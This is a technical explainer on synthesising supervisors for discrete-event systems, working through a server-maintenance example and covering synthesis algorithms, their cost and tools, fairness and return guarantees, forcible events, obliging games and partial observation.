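1. Combine the plant and the requirement into one automaton whose states record everything the requirement depends on.
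2. Delete the forbidden states.
3. Test (a): delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
4. Test (b): delete every state from which no path through the remaining states leads to a marked state.
5. Repeat (a) and (b) until neither deletes anything.
6. If the initial state is gone, no supervisor exists. Otherwise, forbid exactly the controllable events that lead from a remaining state to a deleted one.

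Test (b) needs only a single search, which starts from the remaining marked states and follows the arrows backward through the other remaining states. Any state the search doesn't reach has no path to a marked state.

### The maintenance job, step by step

If nonblocking is the only requirement for the maintenance job, steps 1 and 2 change nothing, and all five states enter the first round. Test (a) deletes nothing because no state is missing yet. Test (b) searches backward from Idle. Staged and Restarting have arrows into Idle, and BackupDeleted has an arrow into Restarting. No arrow leads out of Lost, so (b) deletes it.

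In the second round, (a) deletes Restarting because the uncontrollable event fail leads from there to Lost. BackupDeleted passes (a) because its only exit, restart, is controllable. It then fails (b) because restart leads to Restarting, which has been deleted.

The third round deletes nothing, because Staged can still return to Idle through unstage and the event that leads from Staged to BackupDeleted is controllable. Idle and Staged remain, and the supervisor forbids only the event delete in Staged.

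Suppose the owner keeps a second backup elsewhere, which adds a controllable event *restore* from Lost to Idle. The first backward search now reaches all five states, so the algorithm stops at once and the supervisor forbids nothing. The job may lose the server because the server can be restored. If the requirement explicitly forbade Lost, however, step 2 would remove that state despite the *restore* event, and the supervisor would again forbid *delete*.

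In another variant, there is no second backup, and the server automatically deletes the old one whenever disk space runs low, so delete is uncontrollable. The first two rounds are unchanged, but in the third, (a) also removes Staged because the supervisor can no longer stop the job from moving on to BackupDeleted. Only Idle remains, so the supervisor has to forbid staging.

| | Original job | With restore | With uncontrollable delete |
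|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 deletes | Lost | nothing | Lost |
| Round 2 deletes | Restarting, BackupDeleted | | Restarting, BackupDeleted |
| Round 3 deletes | nothing | | Staged |
| Round 4 deletes | | | nothing |
| States that remain | Idle, Staged | all five | Idle |
| Forbidden events | delete in Staged | none | stage in Idle |

If stage were uncontrollable too, the fourth round would delete Idle, and no nonblocking supervisor would exist.

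### Combining the plant and the requirement

Step 1 matters when the requirement depends on the past. In another of Cai's printer examples, the printer may break down only once. The requirement is a second automaton with two states, "no breakdown yet" and "one breakdown", and no breakdown arrow leaves the second state. The two automata run side by side, and each state of the combination is a pair, such as "working, one breakdown". A pair is marked if both of its parts are marked.

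In the pair "working, one breakdown", the printer can break down again, but the requirement does not allow it. To apply test (a), we can draw the missing breakdown arrow to an extra forbidden state. Breakdown is uncontrollable, so (a) deletes the pair. The resulting supervisor lets the owner sell or repair the printer after its first breakdown but never lets a repaired printer start again, so a repaired printer stays in its marked idle state permanently.

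The combination can have more states than the plant because it also tracks the requirement's state. *Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0* (Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of theme park vehicles that has about 295,000 states without a supervisor and 6.7 million with one.

Cai's version of the algorithm assumes that the plant is nonblocking. If it is not, Cai says to *trim* it first, which means deleting all states that are unreachable or not coreachable. For the maintenance job this would be a serious mistake, because trimming removes Lost from the plant, along with the fail event. Restarting would then pass test (a), and the supervisor would allow delete, although the real server can still fail to restart.

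The uncontrollable events in test (a) must therefore come from the untrimmed plant. FAU, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, gives compatible advice in its software library's documentation. If the plant is blocking, the user can keep everything the plant can generate as the plant language and use the requirement to limit which strings count as complete.

### Why the two deletions must alternate

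Removing a state under test (a) may cut off other states' only path to a marked state, so they then fail (b). When a state is removed under (b), states that passed (a) may now fail it because an uncontrollable event leads from them to the removed state. In the variant with an uncontrollable delete, removing Restarting cuts off BackupDeleted, and removing BackupDeleted makes Staged unsafe. If the algorithm stopped after the second round, it would return a set of states that the job could leave through an uncontrollable event.

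Cai demonstrates the same problem with the warehouse robot. Suppose the robot's upper route passes through locations A, B and C, in that order. An uncontrollable move leads from C into the human workers' station, so (a) deletes C. Every path from B to the drop-off point goes through C, so (b) deletes B. The robot can still get from A to the drop-off point another way, but no traffic light controls the move from A to B, so (a) deletes A. The supervisor therefore has to keep the robot from entering the upper route, three locations before the workers' station.

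Replacing the backward search in (b) with a quicker local check is also risky. Ziller and Cury published an algorithm that keeps a list of bad states and works through it once. For each bad state, it checks the unmarked states that have a controllable event leading there. It adds such a state to the list only if that event is the state's only exit.

This works for the original maintenance job, but suppose the job could also go from BackupDeleted to a new state, Inspecting, and back. After Restarting is deleted, each of these two states would still have an exit to the other, so the algorithm would keep both and allow delete. The job could then end up in a livelock. A backward search from Idle reaches neither state, so test (b) would delete them.

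Ziller and Cury found the flaw in discussions with researchers at the University of Toronto and added a note to their paper. The corrected algorithm checks at the end for states that cannot reach a marked state, adds any it finds to the list and starts processing again.

Cai's algorithm for requirements with memory has a different gap. Its loop begins only if test (a) finds something to delete, so if two nonblocking automata conflict but their combination passes (a), the algorithm returns the combination without applying (b). Running both tests at least once, as in the steps above, avoids this.

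### Why the algorithm stops, and why its answer is right

Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so an automaton with N states needs at most N + 1 rounds. Reniers and Cai use a similar argument for supervisors that can also force events. Their algorithm removes states and transitions but never adds any, so it must also terminate.

When the algorithm stops, the remaining states form a recoverable set, because any violation of the two conditions would have led to another deletion. The algorithm also never deletes a state in K↑. Suppose it did, and consider the first such deletion. Step 2 deletes only forbidden states, and K↑ contains none. Test (a) deletes a state only if an uncontrollable event leads from it to a deleted state, but uncontrollable events from K↑ lead only to states in K↑, none of which has been deleted yet. Test (b) deletes a state only if it has no path to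 a mark, but each state in K↑ has a path inside K↑ that is still intact.

The remaining set therefore contains K↑. It cannot be larger, because K↑ contains every recoverable set of permitted states, so the two sets are equal. By the previous section's argument, step 6 then produces the most permissive supervisor.

The proof does not depend on the order of the tests. CIF, the synthesis tool that Hendriks and colleagues describe, applies (b) before (a) in each round. It can also delete unreachable states, which makes the result easier for engineers to read but does not change what the supervised plant can do.

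A *fixed point* of an operation is a set that the operation leaves unchanged. K↑ is the largest set of permitted states that both tests leave unchanged. Ramadge and Wonham likewise characterise the largest controllable language as the largest fixed point of an operation on languages. *Synthesis of Orchestrations and Choreographies* (2019) instead defines the standard algorithm through a *least* fixed point. The two descriptions are compatible because the largest set of states one can keep corresponds to the smallest set one has to delete.

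### What the computation costs

Suppose the combined automaton has N states and T transitions. Each round examines every state and transition at most a fixed number of times, so it takes time proportional to N + T. There are at most N + 1 rounds, so the worst-case time is proportional to N(N + T). For a fixed set of events, T grows no faster than N, so the worst-case time is quadratic in N.

Ramadge and Wonham give a bound of the same order. If the plant has m states and the requirement has n, the combination has at most mn states. They report a running time of order m²n² when every prefix of a permitted string is also permitted. They state that the general case, which includes marks, takes time polynomial in m and n.

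A plant can need that many rounds. In the maintenance job with an uncontrollable delete, no round removes more than two states. A long chain of similar steps would need about one round for every two states, and most of the work would be re-examining states that had already passed.

The bound can become large because N can grow exponentially with the number of components in the plant. It also assumes an algorithm that handles states one at a time, whereas some tools use formulas that describe whole sets of states.

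These *symbolic* methods often start from *extended finite automata*, which have variables as well as states. An arrow can have a *guard*, a condition that must hold for the event to occur. In *Nonblocking and safe control of discrete-event systems modeled as extended finite automata*, Ouedraogo, Kumar and colleagues (2011) compute the most permissive supervisor by tightening the guards until the plant cannot reach any forbidden or blocking state. CIF builds on their algorithm and stores each formula as a *binary decision diagram*. This is a graph in which every node tests one yes-or-no variable and has a branch for each answer, and every route ends in "true" or "false". A small diagram can describe a very large number of states, and tests (a) and (b) become operations on diagrams.

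Hendriks and colleagues timed CIF on 23 models, using a laptop and the tool's default settings. Four of the results show how little the number of states reveals about the running time:

| Model | States without a supervisor | Time to compute the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Movable road bridge | 5.9 × 10³³ | 0.30 seconds |
| Waterway lock | 6.0 × 10³² | 0.73 seconds |
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 4.4 seconds |
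| Wafer scanner, simplified | 5.3 × 10⁵ | 97 seconds |

The wafer scanner, a machine used to make computer chips, has far fewer states than the bridge but took over 300 times as long. The worst-case bound for the symbolic algorithm is also quadratic in the number of states, so it does not predict the longer time.

In the Sudoku model, each event writes a number into a cell, and the marked states are the correctly completed grids. All the events are controllable, so test (a) deletes no states. Test (b) deletes every partly filled grid that can no longer lead to a solution, which leaves about 16 million of the 153 billion states. The supervisor then forbids a number if writing it would make the puzzle unsolvable, even if the conflict would only appear several moves later.

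The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of its variables. For the formula "(a and b) or (c and d)", the order a, b, c, d gives four nodes, while a, c, b, d gives six. Hendriks and colleagues reduced the time for the wafer scanner from 97 seconds to about four by adjusting the variable order and other settings.

They caution that many of the 23 models come from their own academic community and industrial partners, and that developers tuned the tool largely on the same models, so an engineer with a new model can't rely on similar times and may have to experiment with the settings.

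### What the supervisor stores and looks up

The entire search is done before the plant starts. At run time, the supervisor only tracks the current state and looks up which events to forbid there. For the original maintenance job, a two-row table is enough. It forbids no events in Idle and only delete in Staged.

TCT, a program that Wonham and his students created in the 1990s, produces the supervisor in this form. According to its command reference, *TCT*, the command *supcon* computes the supervisor as an automaton, and *condat* then lists the events to disable in each state. CIF instead gives each controllable event a guard. In the maintenance job, the guard for delete would be "false", and the other guards would add no restriction. By default, CIF simplifies the guards to show only the restrictions that the supervisor adds to those in the plant and the requirements. Engineers can then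 generate code from the result, for example in C or Java, or for the industrial controllers that run factory equipment.

The algorithm often produces a supervisor that is larger than necessary. Many of its states may forbid the same events, as in Ramadge and Wonham's cat-and-mouse example, where two states are enough. Finding the smallest equivalent supervisor is much harder than finding a correct one. Ramadge and Wonham report that deciding whether a given supervisor has an equivalent with at most k states is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They add that in many applications a well-structured supervisor is probably more valuable than a minimal one. TCT's *supreduce* command looks for a smaller supervisor and estimates a lower bound on the possible size. If the reduced supervisor's size equals that bound, it is as small as possible.

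### Software

Readers can try the maintenance job in TCT or in PyTCT, Cai's free Python extension, which also runs in a web browser. TCT gives controllable events odd numbers and uncontrollable events even ones, so changing delete's number from odd to even makes it uncontrollable and produces the variant in which the supervisor forbids staging. When nonblocking is the only requirement, the *allevents* command creates a suitable requirement automaton, which has a single marked state and allows every event.

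CIF is part of the Eclipse Supervisory Control Engineering Toolkit (ESCET), an open-source project that grew out of research at Eindhoven University of Technology. ESCET has had a new version roughly every three months since April 2021, according to its release list. Hendriks (2026) announced version 12.0 on 30 June 2026 in *Eclipse ESCET v12.0 released*. The timings above are for version 4.0, from June 2024. ESCET can also convert some CIF models for use in Supremica, another tool that combines extended finite automata with binary decision diagrams. TCT uses ordinary automata and no decision diagrams, so it suits small examples better than models the size of the bridge.

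FAU's library, libFAUDES, has two similarly named functions, SupConNB and SupConClosed. According to the documentation for version 2.32f (December 2024), SupConNB takes the marked states into account, while SupConClosed considers only which strings the plant can generate. For the maintenance job with no forbidden states, SupConClosed would return the entire plant and forbid nothing, so the job could still end up in Lost. A user would not see this danger in the documentation's introductory example, because both functions return the same automaton for it.

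## Does nonblocking mean that the system will return?

A nonblocking system can always return to a marked state, but it may never do so. Suppose we change the maintenance job so that fail leads from Restarting back to BackupDeleted, where somebody can try again. No event leads to Lost any more, and every other state has a path to Idle. The job is now nonblocking without a supervisor, so synthesis would forbid nothing. But once the job has deleted the backup, it can alternate between restart and fail forever, even though ok is never more than two steps away.

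The job can also fail to return because it stops. In BackupDeleted, restart is possible, but the model doesn't specify whether anyone attempts it. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) uses *progress* for the assumption that a system never stops in a state it could leave. The paper notes that without this assumption, even a program with two instructions might stop after the first, and nothing interesting can be guaranteed about what will happen. Assuming progress rules out stopping in BackupDeleted but not the endless retries, because events keep occurring during them.

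### Fairness

To exclude the endless retries, one has to assume that the restart won't fail every time. Computer scientists call such assumptions *fairness*, and they distinguish two strengths:

- *Weak fairness*: if a transition is possible in every state from some point on, it eventually occurs.
- *Strong fairness*: if a transition is possible infinitely often, it occurs infinitely often.

Weak fairness doesn't help the maintenance job. During the retries, ok is possible in Restarting but not in BackupDeleted, so it never stays possible. Under strong fairness, ok has to occur, because the job would otherwise enter Restarting infinitely often.

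Strong fairness is enough to ensure that every finite nonblocking system reaches a marked state. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that if strong fairness applies to every transition, all runs reach a given set of states exactly when every reachable state has a path to that set. Nonblocking is this path condition applied to the set of marked states.

To prove this, consider a run that never stops. It must visit some state infinitely often, because there are only finitely many states. Suppose the shortest path from that state to a marked state has n transitions. The first transition is possible infinitely often, so by fairness it occurs infinitely often, and the run also keeps visiting a state n − 1 transitions from a marked state. It follows by induction that the run visits a marked state infinitely often. Conversely, a blocking system can enter a state from which no path leads to a marked state,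 so it may never return, even under fairness.

The assumption has to cover each transition separately. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024) also defines strong fairness for actions, which correspond to event labels, but this version is too weak here. Suppose the job can run a test restart from BackupDeleted, and a successful test is also labelled ok and leads back to BackupDeleted. The job could then alternate between successful tests and failed restarts forever. The label ok would occur infinitely often, but the job would never return to Idle.

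Fairness also has a probabilistic version. If each restart fails with probability p < 1, independently of earlier attempts, the probability of n failures in a row is pⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, so the job returns with probability 1. More generally, van Glabbeek and Höfner show that strong fairness guarantees that a system reaches a set of states exactly when it does so with probability 1 for every choice of positive transition probabilities. The wait can still be long. With p = 0.99, the first hundred restarts have a 37 percent chance of all failing.

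### When the assumption fails

Those probabilities have to stay fixed. Suppose each attempt damages the hardware, so that the first restart succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16, and so on. The probability that every attempt fails is then

(3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × … = 1/2

Restart failures are even worse when their cause persists. If an error in a configuration file makes the restart fail, the next restart will fail the same way. An attacker who can crash the server during every restart can also keep the job from returning for as long as the attack lasts. The automaton is the same in these cases as it is for a server whose restarts fail by chance, so a nonblocking check gives the same result for all of them.

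Van Glabbeek and Höfner consider it unwarranted to assume fairness by default. In their example, Bob keeps phoning Alice, who can answer or do something else, such as eat an apple. Under strong fairness she eventually answers, but a real Alice might not want to talk to him. They accept the assumption in special cases, such as checking a protocol that resends lost messages. No such protocol can work if the channel loses every message, so assuming that some get through lets engineers look for other errors.

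They propose a weaker assumption, *justness*, for general use. Roughly, if some components are ready to take a step together, at least one of them will eventually take part in some step. Justness permits the endless retries, because the server that could have produced *ok* takes part in *fail* instead.

Sometimes a designer can enforce fairness instead of assuming it. A scheduler can make sure that every waiting program gets its turn, though it can't make a broken server restart. Enforcing fairness can take a lot of memory. Van Glabbeek and Höfner cite a result by Fischer and Paterson about a clerk who serves n windows at which customers may come and go. A strongly fair schedule needs at least n! memory states, while a weakly fair one needs only n. For five windows, that is at least 120 states instead of five.

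### Why the classical theory asks for less

Without assuming fairness, a supervisor can guarantee that the retrying job returns to Idle only by forbidding delete. Limiting the number of restarts would not help, because the job would be stuck in BackupDeleted if the last permitted attempt failed. Forbidding delete would rule out all upgrades because of a run that may be extremely unlikely. A nonblocking supervisor allows the upgrades, and someone who knows the server has to judge whether the restarts will eventually succeed.

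The weaker property also suits a supervisor that can only forbid events. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) points out that supervisory control has no turns and that the environment may always act first. If a controllable event leads back to a marked state and an uncontrollable one leads elsewhere, the uncontrollable event may come first every time. Allowing the controllable event therefore makes a return possible but doesn't guarantee it.

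Finally, nonblocking allows a single most permissive supervisor, but a guaranteed return may not, for the same reason as when the job had to eventually stop staging and withdrawing upgrades. Suppose a controllable event *edit* lets somebody change a staged upgrade and leads from Staged back to Staged. If the job must return to Idle again and again, without any fairness assumption, the supervisor has to forbid delete, as before, and also prevent endless editing.

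A supervisor can limit the job to n edits each time it enters Staged. After the nth edit, only unstage is possible, so the job returns to Idle, assuming progress. This works for every n, but a supervisor that allowed everything these supervisors allow would have no limit, so somebody could edit forever.

In *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, Majumdar and Schmuck trace the problem to what a supervisor can observe. A most permissive supervisor would have to forbid the event "eventually". But a supervisor bases each decision on a finite history, so if it allows every finite beginning of an infinite run, it allows the whole run.

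A designer therefore has to choose a limit, but the limit can change during the run. Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *On-Line Permissive Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems for scLTL Specifications*, describe a supervisor that uses two functions at each step. One gives the smallest number of steps from each state to the goal, and the other gives a level of permissiveness that changes over time. The supervisor can adjust the balance between freedom and progress as the plant runs and still guarantee that the plant reaches the goal.

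### Requiring every infinite run to visit marks

Jiao, Zhang and Cai (2021), in *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior*, build the stronger guarantee into the definition. A closed loop is *ω-nonblocking* if

- it is nonblocking,
- it can always continue, so that every history is the beginning of an infinite run, and
- every infinite run visits marked states infinitely often.

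They call the last condition freedom from livelock. The condition is stricter than the term usually implies, because a livelock ordinarily has no way out. Here, any loop without a marked state violates the condition, even if the system could leave it at any time. The second condition also rules out stopping permanently in a marked state, so the definition doesn't suit a program that handles one request and ends.

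In their example, a robot moves between five zones. It can recharge in two of them, must stay out of a dangerous one, and has to keep inspecting zone 1. A supervisor computed with earlier methods lets the robot alternate between zone 1 and a neighbouring zone forever, so it inspects but never recharges. Adding the recharging zones to the states that the robot must keep visiting doesn't solve this, because the robot could then meet the requirement by recharging repeatedly without inspecting zone 1. A requirement to visit states that are both marked and inspected couldn't be met, because no zone is both.

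The algorithm keeps one language of finite strings and one of infinite runs. It starts by removing every infinite run that eventually stops visiting marked states. It then shrinks each language in turn to its largest controllable part until both have the same prefixes. A largest pair of languages always exists, but a supervisor may be unable to enforce it, since the pair can exclude an infinite run while including all its prefixes. The last step therefore breaks each remaining loop that never satisfies the requirement by forbidding a controllable event in it.

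In the maintenance job, that step would remove edit from Staged altogether, although a supervisor with a counter could safely allow a thousand edits. Requiring ω-nonblocking therefore means losing a unique best solution, and sometimes losing useful behaviour that a more complex supervisor could have kept.

Jiao and colleagues compare their method with Seow's, in which the designer declares some uncontrollable events fair and these events bring the system back to a marked state. To apply Seow's method to the robot example, the designer would first have to relabel two controllable events as uncontrollable, and the resulting supervisor would be more restrictive.

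### Setting a bound on the number of steps

A supervisor can guarantee that a job will return without limiting how many steps that takes. For example, it could allow one edit on the first visit to Staged, two on the second, three on the third and so on. The job would return every time, but no fixed number of steps would always be enough. This supervisor needs unlimited memory. If a closed-loop system has finitely many states and no unmarked loops, it cannot visit the same unmarked state twice before reaching a marked one, so the number of steps from any unmarked state to a marked one is at most the number of unmarked states.

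That bound may be far too large for a user. Zhang and colleagues let the designer choose a bound N instead. A closed loop is *quantitatively nonblocking* for N if it is nonblocking and every path from an unmarked state to the next marked state has at most N steps. Plain nonblocking requires only that some path to a marked state exists.

In their delivery example, the vehicle must be able to reach one of its two service zones within three steps, whichever route it takes. An ordinary nonblocking supervisor does not guarantee this, because the vehicle can shuttle between zones 3 and 4. From zone 3 it can reach either service zone in one step, but both moves are uncontrollable, so the supervisor cannot choose between them and can only forbid the move to zone 4.

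To compute such a supervisor, the algorithm creates up to N copies of each state to count the steps the system has taken without reaching a mark. It drops any event that would take the count past the limit. For N = 3, the maintenance job gets three copies of Staged. Each edit moves the job to the next copy, and the last copy allows no edit, so the job can make two edits and then has to withdraw the upgrade.

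The standard synthesis algorithm then checks that no removed event was uncontrollable. Running the two algorithms once in this order is enough, because the standard one never lengthens the remaining paths between marks. In the opposite order, the step-counting algorithm could remove an uncontrollable event after the check. A designer also cannot safely write the deadline as an ordinary requirement and combine it with others, because the combination may remove some of the marks the deadline relied on.

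For the retrying job, any supervisor must forbid delete whatever the value of N, because it cannot prevent the failures that would use up the limit.

Unlike a return without a deadline, a return within N steps has a most permissive supervisor. If two languages both meet the limit, so does their union, because any completed string in the union belongs to one of the two languages, where the next mark comes within N steps. The designer has already chosen which n to use, which the unlimited edits left open. But the running time grows in proportion to N, and the bound is on the number of events, so it doesn't limit how many minutes or hours a return takes.

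Zhang and colleagues also consider a separate bound for each marked state. For example, the vehicle might have to reach zone 1 within three steps and zone 2 within four, from wherever it is. A supervisor that only guarantees that the vehicle will reach one of the two zones can fail this requirement, because the vehicle might shuttle between zones 2 and 3 without reaching zone 1.

### Forcing an event before the plant acts

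Suppose the server retries automatically, so restart is uncontrollable. Suppose also that somebody adds an event, *rebuild*, that makes a new backup and returns the job from BackupDeleted to Idle. A supervisor that can only forbid events cannot make the job take this route, because another restart may always come first. If rebuild is forcible, the supervisor can let the server try three times and then force rebuild, which returns the job to Idle.

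Reniers and Cai adapt the controllability condition to such cases. A language K is *forcibly controllable* if, after every string in pre(K), at least one of these holds:

- every uncontrollable event that can come next leads to a string in pre(K), or
- some forcible event leads to a string in pre(K), and no non-forcible event does.

Their synthesis algorithm resembles the ordinary one, except when an uncontrollable event leads from a state to a deleted state. If a forcible event can prevent the uncontrollable one, the algorithm keeps the first state and records that it relied on forcing there. If a later round deletes all the states to which the forcible events lead, the supervisor can no longer use them to prevent the uncontrollable event, so the algorithm deletes the first state too.

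The algorithm would not force rebuild by itself, because it requires only nonblocking, and the job with automatic retries is already nonblocking. The designer has to add a requirement that forbids a fourth restart. Ordinary synthesis would then forbid delete, because it cannot stop the server from trying again. With forcing, the job can keep upgrading, and the supervisor intervenes only after the third failure.

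Forcing an event prevents good outcomes as well as bad ones. If the original maintenance job had a forcible abort from Restarting to Idle, forcing it would prevent both fail and ok, so no restart could finish. Reniers and Cai's most permissive supervisor may also offer several forcible events at once and leave the choice open. An implementation can force only one at a time, and they point out that a most permissive supervisor then generally doesn't exist.

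### Reactive synthesis and obliging games

*Reactive synthesis* is a branch of computer science concerned with constructing programs from logical specifications. The program must meet its specification whatever its environment does. Few programs can do this in every environment, so designers often state the task as an implication, A ⇒ S, which means that if the environment satisfies the assumption A, the whole system must satisfy the specification S.

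Fairness fits naturally here. For the retrying job, A could be "if there are infinitely many restarts, infinitely many of them succeed", and S could be "the job returns to Idle infinitely often". A supervisor can then allow delete again, because an endless series of failed restarts violates A, and the supervisor has to guarantee S only when A holds. It still has to limit the edits, since somebody who edits forever never attempts a restart and so does not violate A.

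With other assumptions, though, a supervisor can satisfy the implication by making A false. Majumdar and Schmuck give an example with three states, p0, p1 and p2. The assumption A is that the plant keeps visiting p2, and the specification S is that it keeps visiting p1. A supervisor that forbids every controllable event keeps the plant in p0 forever. This makes A false, so A ⇒ S is true even though the plant never visits p1. Similarly, if a specification applies only when upgrades keep succeeding, a supervisor could meet it by never allowing an upgrade.

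Supervisory control excludes such solutions with a *nonconflicting* requirement. Every finite history under the supervisor must be the start of an infinite run that satisfies A. This is the counterpart of nonblocking for systems that never end. It cannot be written as a condition on individual runs, because it depends on which other runs are still possible.

Majumdar and Schmuck therefore translate the problem into an *obliging game*. At each move the supervisor chooses which events to allow, and the plant then picks one of them. The supervisor has to meet two conditions:

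- A strong condition must hold in every play, whatever the plant does. Here it is A ⇒ S.
- A weak condition must always remain achievable if the plant cooperates. Here it is A.

Existing methods can solve an obliging game after turning it into an ordinary game on a larger graph. Majumdar and Schmuck explain the construction with two copies of the original game. In the upper copy, the plant picks events as usual. At any point it can instead let the supervisor choose, which moves play to the lower copy. If the plant leaves every later choice to the supervisor too, the supervisor must produce a run that satisfies both A and A ⇒ S. Only the supervisor is then making decisions, so finding the run is a simple path search. A supervisor that had made A impossible would lose as soon as the plant handed over its choices.

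The larger graph can take a lot of computation to solve. If the original game has n states, the new one has about n · k² · k! · 2^O(l) states, where k and l measure the complexity of the strong and the weak condition. The factor k² · k! is 54 for k = 3 and 3,000 for k = 5. Thistle had already solved the same control problem in 1995 by manipulating automata directly, but Majumdar and Schmuck know of no implementation of the full algorithm. Their translation lets engineers use existing symbolic tools for reactive synthesis.

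## What if the supervisor cannot see every event?

The supervisors so far have seen every event, but many plants lack the sensors for that. Suppose that while an upgrade is in Staged, a background program may copy the maintenance job's old backup to another machine, and that the copy makes it possible to undo a failed restart. A supervisor that sees the copying can forbid delete only until it happens. If the supervisor can't see the copying, the histories "stage" and "stage copy" look the same, and it has to make the same decision after both. Since there may be no copy, it must forbid delete even when there is one.

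The theory also divides events into *observable* and *unobservable* ones, independently of whether they are controllable. For example, a supervisor may be able to lock a door but have no sensor that detects when somebody opens it. The *projection* P deletes the unobservable events from a string, so if *copy* is unobservable, P(stage copy delete) = stage delete. Ramadge and Wonham also consider projections that make two different events look alike. In either case, the supervisor bases its decision after a history s on P(s) alone.

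### Observability

A language K is *observable* if the following holds for every event σ and all strings s and s′ in pre(K) with P(s) = P(s′):

if sσ is in pre(K) and s′σ is in L(G), then s′σ is in pre(K).

If K permits an event after one history, the same event must not lead out of pre(K) after another history that looks the same to the supervisor. This condition fails for a language that permits delete only after copy, with s = "stage copy", s′ = "stage" and σ = delete.

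Feng Lin and Wonham introduced observability in 1988. The existence theorem for supervisors that see every event has two conditions, and observability is a third, needed when some events are hidden. *Deterministic and Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the result that, for a nonempty K ⊆ Lm(G), a nonblocking supervisor with Lm(S/G) = K exists if and only if K is controllable, Lm(G)-closed and observable.

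Observability is necessary because the supervisor issues the same set of allowed events after s and s′. If that set includes σ, then σ can also follow s′ whenever the plant can produce it there. Conversely, suppose K meets all three conditions. After each observation, the supervisor can allow all uncontrollable events, plus every controllable event that K permits after at least one history matching the observation. By observability, these controllable events don't lead out of pre(K) after any other matching history. The rest of the proof is the same as with full observation.

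### Losing the single best supervisor

Suppose a workshop has a machine and a maintenance hatch. Event α opens the hatch, and β starts the machine. The supervisor can forbid either event, but it has a sensor only for the machine. Nobody can open the hatch while the machine is running, so the plant can generate only ε, α, β and αβ. Each event is harmless alone, but the machine must not start after somebody has opened the hatch. Every state except the one after αβ is marked.

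| Supervisor | Can somebody open the hatch? | Can the machine start? |
|---|---|---|
| Sees both events | Yes | Yes, if the hatch is closed |
| Cannot see α, allows α | Yes | Never |
| Cannot see α, forbids α | Never | Yes |

A supervisor that sees both events can allow both at the start and disable β once α has occurred. Without a sensor on the hatch, it cannot detect when to disable β, so it can allow only one of the two events. The languages {ε, α} and {ε, β} are both controllable and observable, but their union is not observable, because the histories ε and α look the same to the supervisor, yet β must be allowed after ε and disabled after α.

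The union argument that gave a single most permissive supervisor therefore no longer works. Both restricted supervisors are maximally permissive, or *maximal* for short, but neither allows everything the other does. The marked states can sometimes rule out one of them. If only the state after β were marked, a supervisor that allowed α would be blocking, because the machine could not be started once the hatch was open.

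### Normality

One classical response is to replace observability with a stricter condition that unions preserve. Ramadge and Wonham call a prefix-closed language K, one that contains every prefix of its strings, *normal* if

K = L(G) ∩ P⁻¹(P(K)),

where P⁻¹(P(K)) is the set of all strings that look like a string in K. If several of the plant's histories look alike, a normal language contains all of them or none. Every normal language is observable. Because the union of normal languages is normal, any prefix-closed requirement has a largest sublanguage that is both controllable and normal, though it may be empty.

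In the workshop, β and αβ look alike to the supervisor, so a normal language that contains β must also contain the forbidden string αβ. The largest normal solution is therefore {ε, α}, which leaves the hatch unlocked and never lets the machine start. This is probably not what the owner would choose.

Normality has this effect because it never lets a supervisor forbid an unobservable event. If s is in K and α is unobservable, sα looks the same as s, so K must contain sα too. Suppose the only requirement were that nobody opens the hatch, an event we call α. A supervisor could lock the hatch, but the largest normal solution would be empty, since any normal language that contains the empty string ε also contains α.

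An example from Ramadge and Wonham also shows that a normal solution can be stricter than necessary. Two vehicles travel along a one-way track from station A to station B. The track has four sections, and the vehicles must never be in the same section at once. Stoplights control entry to sections 1, 2 and 4, but no detector reports a move from section 1 to section 2. Under the largest normal solution, the vehicle that leaves later has to wait at A until the other has entered section 4. It may then go as far as section 3, where it waits for the other to arrive at B. The supervisor never uses the light between sections 1 and 2, because that would forbid an unobservable event. With that light, it could let the later vehicle into section 1 as soon as the other had entered section 3.

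Requiring normality forbids nothing extra if every controllable event is observable. All unobservable events are then uncontrollable, so no supervisor could have forbidden them anyway. Under this assumption, normality and observability coincide for controllable languages, as Yin and Lafortune point out in *On Maximal Permissiveness in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems*, and there is again a single best solution. Goorden and Reniers, in *Supervisor synthesis under partial observation of uncontrollable events using full observation synthesis*, consider the assumption unrestrictive in practice. They also mention *relative observability*, a 2015 condition by Cai and others that is weaker than normality and stronger than observability, but can still forbid more than necessary.

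### Estimating the state

A supervisor with missing sensors can keep track of every state the plant might be in. It starts with the set {q0} and repeats three steps:

1. Choose which events to allow.
2. Add every state that the plant can reach through allowed unobservable events.
3. When an observable event occurs, keep only the states in which it was possible and replace each with the state it leads to.

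The resulting set is called a *state estimate*. In the workshop, the first estimate contains only the state with the hatch closed. If the supervisor allows α, step 2 adds the state with the hatch open, and the supervisor must then forbid β because it would be unsafe in one of the two states. If the supervisor forbids α, the estimate doesn't grow, and it can allow β. The supervisor's decisions therefore affect how precisely it can estimate the state, as well as what the plant can do.

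A plant with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible nonempty estimates, and in bad cases a computation may need a large share of them. Masopust's *Complexity of Infimal Observable Superlanguages* shows this for a related problem, finding the smallest prefix-closed observable language that contains a given one. If the smallest automaton for the given language has n states, an automaton for the result never needs more than 2ⁿ + 1 states. Masopust constructs languages with only three events, one of them unobservable, for which it needs at least ¾ · 2ⁿ − 1. For n = 20, that is 786,431 states. No algorithm can write out such an automaton in time polynomial in n. Synthesis under partial observation is a different computation, but Ramadge and Wonham report that the general problem is NP-complete or worse.

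Goorden and Reniers show that the standard synthesis algorithm can miss blocking in the real plant if it treats the estimates as the states of a new, fully observable plant. Suppose an unobservable, uncontrollable event may take the plant from state 0 to state 1. The event a leads from 0 to a marked state 2, but from 1 to an unmarked dead end 3. In the new automaton, a leads from {0, 1} to {2, 3}, which counts as marked because it contains 2. The new automaton is therefore nonblocking, even though the real plant can get stuck in 3.

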